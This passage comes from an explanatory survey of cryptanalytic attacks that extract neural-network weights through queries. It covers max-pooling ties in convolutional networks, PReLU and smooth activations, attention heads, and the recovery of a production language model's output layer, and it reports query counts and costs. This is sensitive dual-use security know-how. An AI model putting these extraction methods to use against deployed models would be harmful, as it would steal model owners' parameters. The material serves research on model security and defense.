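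Recurrent networks share weights too, because they apply the same neurons at every step of a sequence. Over ten steps, one neuron can have ten critical hyperplanes but still has only one set of weights. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction to recurrent networks.

### Bends that come from max pooling

Most convolutional networks also have pooling layers, which replace each small block of values, often 2 by 2, with a single number. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no bends. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in the block, and this changes which bends an attacker can see.

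Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their attack would work on convolutional networks without modification. Chen, Tang and colleagues found two reasons why this fails with max pooling. Both show up if we pool neurons A and B from the small example network, so that the output is max(ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). On the line x₂ = 1, A switches at x₁ = 0, but this critical point is invisible because B's output is larger and keeps the pooled output at 1. The pooled output does bend at x₁ = 1, where A overtakes B, although neither neuron's total is zero there.

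These ties can greatly outnumber the visible ReLU critical points. Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 bends from a network with one 5 by 5 filter in each of two convolutional layers. They found 1,400 ReLU critical points and 6,487 ties in the first layer, and 15 ReLU critical points and 1,548 ties in the second.

A tie also gives the attacker an equation for the filter. Suppose a filter with neuron C's weights (2, 1) and bias −2 slides along three inputs. It forms two neurons, with totals 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 and 2x₂ + x₃ − 2. At (1, 2, 0) both totals equal 2, so the pooling layer is about to switch from one neuron to the other. If the attacker writes a and b for the unknown weights, the tie means that

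a·1 + b·2 = a·2 + b·0,

so a = 2b, which is the correct ratio. A filter with 25 weights needs slightly more than 25 ties. To find out which two neurons tied, the attacker measures the bend, which is the difference between two shifted copies of the filter, and looks at where its nonzero values begin and end.

The equation has only as many unknowns as the filter has weights, whereas measuring a ReLU critical point in the second layer of this network means solving for all 196 of the layer's inputs. Ties therefore gave more precise weights with fewer queries. They also reveal the filter's sign, because the tied neurons must be the largest in their block and would come out as the smallest if the sign were wrong.

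The bias cancels because it is on both sides of the equation, so the attacker still needs at least one ReLU critical point per filter. If the attacker finds none, Chen and colleagues use the recovered weights to search for an input where one neuron's total is near zero and the others in its block are well below zero.

Ties can reveal a filter even when all its neurons are persistent. If the bias in the example were 1,000 instead of −2, both neurons would stay active on ordinary inputs, but they would still tie at (1, 2, 0) and give the same ratio. The attacker can then recover the filter's weights without reaching any ReLU critical points.

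### What the convolutional attacks cost

Chen and colleagues tested the attack in the raw-output setting, assuming that the attacker knows the architecture. The table shows the resources needed to recover the convolutional layers of five networks. The LeNet-5 in the table is a modern version with ReLU and max pooling.

| Network | Neurons in convolutional layers | Weights and biases in those layers | Queries |
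|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, one layer | 36 | 10 | 2⁹·⁹⁸ (1,000) |
| MNIST, two layers | 884 | 52 | 2¹⁵·⁰⁶ (34,000) |
| MNIST, three layers | 1,344 | 78 | 2¹⁶·⁹⁰ (122,000) |
| CIFAR-10, two layers | 4,096 | 196 | 2¹⁸·³⁷ (339,000) |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, two layers | 6,304 | 2,572 | 2²⁷·²⁹ (164 million) |

Within this table, the number of neurons and the number of parameters both rank the networks in the same order as the number of queries. Neither predicts how sharply the queries increase in the last step, where the neurons increase 1.5-fold, the parameters 13-fold and the queries 484-fold. Part of the reason may be that LeNet-5's second layer has 16 different filters with 150 weights each, and the attacker can't combine points from different filters.

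The hyperplane count is a poor measure of difficulty when comparing these networks with fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 network's convolutional layers have 32 times as many neurons as the hidden layer of 784-128-1, but extracting them took about a ninth as many queries as the 2020 attack used on 784-128-1. The parameter count is a poor measure too. LeNet-5's convolutional layers have about a fortieth as many parameters as 784-128-1, but extracting them took 55 times as many queries.

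Chen and colleagues also used 2²⁷·⁶⁵ (211 million) queries to extract a complete network, a reduced LeNet-5 with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons after the convolutional layers. On the full LeNet-5, they recovered the convolutional layers and 93.3% of the weights in the first fully connected layer. Dead and persistent neurons prevented them from recovering the rest. These neurons were an obstacle only in the part without shared weights.

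A later attack by several of the same researchers needs only the predicted class. For convolutional networks, Chen and colleagues group intersection points by filter, rather than by neuron as they did for the fully connected networks described earlier, so two points from different neurons can be useful together. The attack recovered LeNet-5's convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with 2³⁰·⁹⁶ queries (2.1 billion). An earlier hard-label attack that grouped points by neuron took about 191 hours and 2³²·³⁴ queries for the second layer alone, although its target used average pooling.

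The hard-label attack, which sees only labels, took 13 times as many queries as the raw-output attack on LeNet-5 and about 10,000 times as many on the two-layer MNIST network (2²⁸·³⁵ against 2¹⁵·⁰⁶).

All these attacks assume the architecture is known, but Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that an attacker can infer it from the same measurements. For example, the block of nonzero values gives the filter size, and the shift between blocks from one neuron to the next gives the step between filter positions. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

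### Other functions with sharp bends

The parametric ReLU, or PReLU, bends sharply at zero, as ReLU does. It outputs t when t is positive and s·t when t is negative, where training sets the slope s. With one hidden layer, a PReLU network has the same critical hyperplanes as a ReLU network with the same weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* that the differential attack still recovers the weights, but that PReLU disrupts the older methods of finding signs.

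With PReLU, nudging a neuron in either direction changes the output, so it no longer reveals the neuron's inactive side. A fraction s of the change passes through on the negative side, which makes the difference that the voting method relies on harder to detect. The vote is then wrong more often, and correcting the errors by trying combinations can take exponential time.

Chen, Dong and colleagues instead recover the sign and slope together, for example by comparing the network's linear functions in two neighbouring regions. The two unknowns are linked because a PReLU neuron with total t, slope s and outgoing weight v has the same effect as one with total −t, slope 1/s and outgoing weight −s·v. Chen, Dong and colleagues assume the attacker knows that every slope is between 0 and 1, so the steeper side must be the positive one. Their attacks take polynomial time and worked on networks trained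 on random data and MNIST, including when the attacker saw only the probabilities of the most likely classes.

They also reported that differential attacks, including the 2020 one, fail on highly expansive networks, whose layers are much wider than their inputs. Adding neurons can therefore obstruct an attack, depending on where they are. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, 2026) have since lifted earlier limits on the slope and structure of PReLU networks in the hard-label setting.

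*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers five more activation functions, with both raw outputs and hard labels: PReLU, Leaky ReLU (whose slope is fixed), ELU, HardTanh and the step function. HardTanh and the step function show that the number of hyperplanes can be a poor measure of the work per neuron.

A HardTanh neuron has twice as many hyperplanes as a ReLU neuron but leaves the attacker less to work out. HardTanh outputs t between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range, so each neuron has two parallel hyperplanes, at t = −1 and t = 1. If neuron C used HardTanh, its lines would be 2x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ = 3. An attacker who has scaled the weights to (1, 1/2) finds the lines at x₁ + x₂/2 = 0.5 and 1.5. These values differ by 1, but t differs by 2 between the lines, so the attacker must double the weights.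 The attacker can therefore find the size of the multiplier from the two hyperplanes, which isn't possible with a ReLU neuron's single hyperplane. The attacker doesn't need the multiplier's sign, because HardTanh(−t) = −HardTanh(t), so reversing the outgoing weight makes up for a wrong sign.

The step function outputs 0 or 1 and, like ReLU, has one hyperplane per neuron. But its output is flat on both sides of the hyperplane, so an attacker can't read the weights from a change in slope. In a network with one hidden layer, the attacker can still find points on the hyperplane and fit the hyperplane to them. With 784 inputs this takes 784 points, or roughly 39,000 queries at 50 per point, compared with about 3,200 for a ReLU neuron.

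### Smooth activations

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU have no sharp bends, so a network that uses them has no critical points of the kind the differential attack needs. It also has no linear regions, or a single region if one counts regions separated by bends. People treated these networks as harder to extract, though they should be the easiest if fewer critical points made extraction easier. Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that both their attack and the 2020 one depended on ReLU-like activations and couldn't extend to smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

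A 1994 proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues mention, had already given reason to doubt that smoothness would protect a network. Fefferman showed that perfect knowledge of a sigmoid network's outputs determines its architecture and weights, up to trivial changes, though his proof didn't provide a practical attack.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that recovers weights and biases when the activation function is nearly linear outside a narrow range, as GELU, SiLU, SELU and the sigmoid are. For example, GELU(5) differs from 5 by less than two millionths, and GELU(−5) differs from 0 by the same amount. Each neuron has a curved band, instead of a sharp bend, around the inputs where its weighted sum plus bias is zero.

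The attack uses the nearly linear zones next to the band together with higher-order derivatives. If no other neuron is inside its own band, the slopes on the two sides differ by the neuron's weights times a constant, just as with ReLU. Inside the band, the attacker can use the curvature. For a neuron in the first layer with weights w and activation function φ, its contribution to the second derivative in directions i and j is

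v·φ″(t)·wᵢ·wⱼ,

where v is the neuron's effect on the output, as before. For neuron C with weights (2, 1), the second derivatives are proportional to 4 in direction x₁ twice, 2 in x₁ and x₂, and 1 in x₂ twice. Dividing the second by the first gives 2/4 = 1/2, the ratio of the weights.

This works at any point where the curvature is large enough to measure, so the attacker doesn't need to find the exact hyperplane. That may help explain why Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover with several other activation functions than with ReLU. They could also identify an unknown activation function from the outputs, and concluded that neither choosing a smooth activation function nor keeping it secret is effective protection.

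The problem of signs remains for some of these functions. GELU and SiLU both satisfy f(t) − f(−t) = t, so reversing a neuron's sign changes its output only by a linear term, as with ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in gated blocks, where the network multiplies each activation by a second, linear value. The attack compares the outputs for an input x and its opposite, −x. If a unit computes SiLU(g·x)·(u·x), the sum of its two outputs is (g·x)·(u·x), which changes sign if the attacker reverses g. The difference stays the same, so the attacker can study the directions and the signs separately.

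### A cost set by the number of inputs

In a smooth network, many neurons may be inside their curved bands at once, and the attacker then measures a mixture of their curvatures. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) work with these mixtures directly. A transformer's feed-forward block is a network with one hidden layer, and each of its outputs combines the same hidden neurons with different weights. Each output's table of second derivatives, called a Hessian, therefore mixes the same neurons' contributions in different proportions. The attacker collects several Hessians and looks for the set of neuron directions that explains all of them.

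With d inputs, estimating all the second derivatives at a point takes one query at the point, two for each input and four for each pair of inputs, for a total of 2d² + 1. Their blocks had 64 inputs, which required 8,193 queries. One set of queries provides the Hessians for every output, and they used 16 of them. The number of hidden neurons doesn't appear in the formula, although a wider block may require more Hessians and a harder search.

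In tests on transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, the attack recovered directions with an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then kept these directions, fitted the other parameters using more queries, and put the copied block back into the classifier. The resulting classifier predicted the same class as the original on more than 92% of images and lost at most 1.24 percentage points of accuracy.

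These copies are much less exact than those from the best ReLU attacks. A cosine of 0.919 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is far from functional equivalence. The attacker also has to send chosen inputs straight into the block and read its output, which an ordinary image classifier or chatbot doesn't allow. Such access might be possible where a company splits a model across several machines.

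Rounding and noise reduced recovery at first, as they did against ReLU attacks with short steps. When Hasan and Vassilev adjusted the step length, the average similarity returned to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise.

The experiments therefore don't support the idea that a network without critical points is safe from extraction. They also don't show that smooth networks are always easier to extract, because the attacks differ in the access they need and in how exact their copies are.

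### Attention and output layers

A transformer's attention layers control how much each word or other token in the input draws on the others. They compute a score for each token and use a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax is smooth, so these layers have no critical points either. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) nevertheless recovers the parameters of a model with a single attention unit, called a head, by choosing very short inputs.

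A simple version shows why this works. If the input has a single token a, softmax gives it a weight of 1, so the output is just the value the model assigns to a. Suppose the attacker learns in this way that token a has a value of 3 and token b a value of 1. If the model returns 2.5 for an input containing both, it must have given a weight of 0.75 and b a weight of 0.25. With two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, and the attacker can reverse it:

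ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10.

This difference is a linear function of the unknown attention parameters, so each query gives one linear equation. If each token is described by d numbers, there are about d² parameters, and the single-head attack needs on the order of d² queries. For d = 64, that is roughly 4,000 queries.

Having several heads complicates extraction because different parameters can give the same outputs. For example, if two heads attend to tokens in the same way, only the sum of their values affects the output. The follow-up, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), notes that the earlier work could identify the heads if their parameters lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces. It also notes that the earlier extension to a one-layer transformer assumes a method for learning the ReLU feed-forward block. Critical points therefore become relevant again when the model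 contains ReLUs.

A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. Because this layer is linear, all possible lists of scores lie in a space of only h dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected more than h such lists from commercial models and counted the independent directions among them, which revealed h. The same calculation gave the layer's weights, up to a linear transformation of the internal numbers.

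They recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20 each, and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovers only one layer, but adding ReLUs to the earlier layers wouldn't increase the number of score lists an attacker needs, because that number depends on h.

An attacker who can see values inside the model can recover more of it with linear algebra. In some systems for private inference, the user's computer does part of the calculation and receives intermediate values in shuffled order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker can undo the shuffling by sending the same prompt many times. Small rounding differences make the intermediate values vary slightly, which lets the attacker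 line them up and solve for each layer's weights. The attack needs at least as many queries as the widest layer has inputs, which is four times the model's internal width. For a width of 1,024, that is at least 4,096 queries.

### Imitation and physical measurements

Nobody seems to have tested whether the region count predicts how well an attacker can imitate a network by training on its outputs. A connection is plausible in extreme cases. The 20-layer sawtooth has about a million pieces between 0 and 1, so 10,000 random examples would land in at most 1% of them, and an imitator that didn't know the pattern would have little information about the rest.

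But the region count can't be a reliable measure of how hard imitation is. Adding the pair of cancelling neurons described earlier raises the region count without changing any output, so an imitator would receive the same training examples and produce the same copy. The difficulty depends on how the function behaves on the inputs the attacker cares about, and a network may be almost linear there even if it has billions of regions elsewhere.

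Physical attacks also avoid having to find critical points. Abad and colleagues cite work by Batina and colleagues, who recovered a network's architecture and parameters from the electromagnetic signals of the device running it. How much an attacker must measure depends on the device, the noise and the number of calculations. A persistent neuron has no critical point for a query attacker to measure, but the device still multiplies the neuron's inputs by its weights each time it runs, so these weights may leak like any others.

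Such measurements tend to be less precise than the best query attacks, but an attacker can combine the two. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses signals from a microcontroller to split a network into linear parts, then recovers the weights of each part from the predicted classes. The attack also works on networks that aren't fully connected, which earlier hard-label query attacks couldn't handle.
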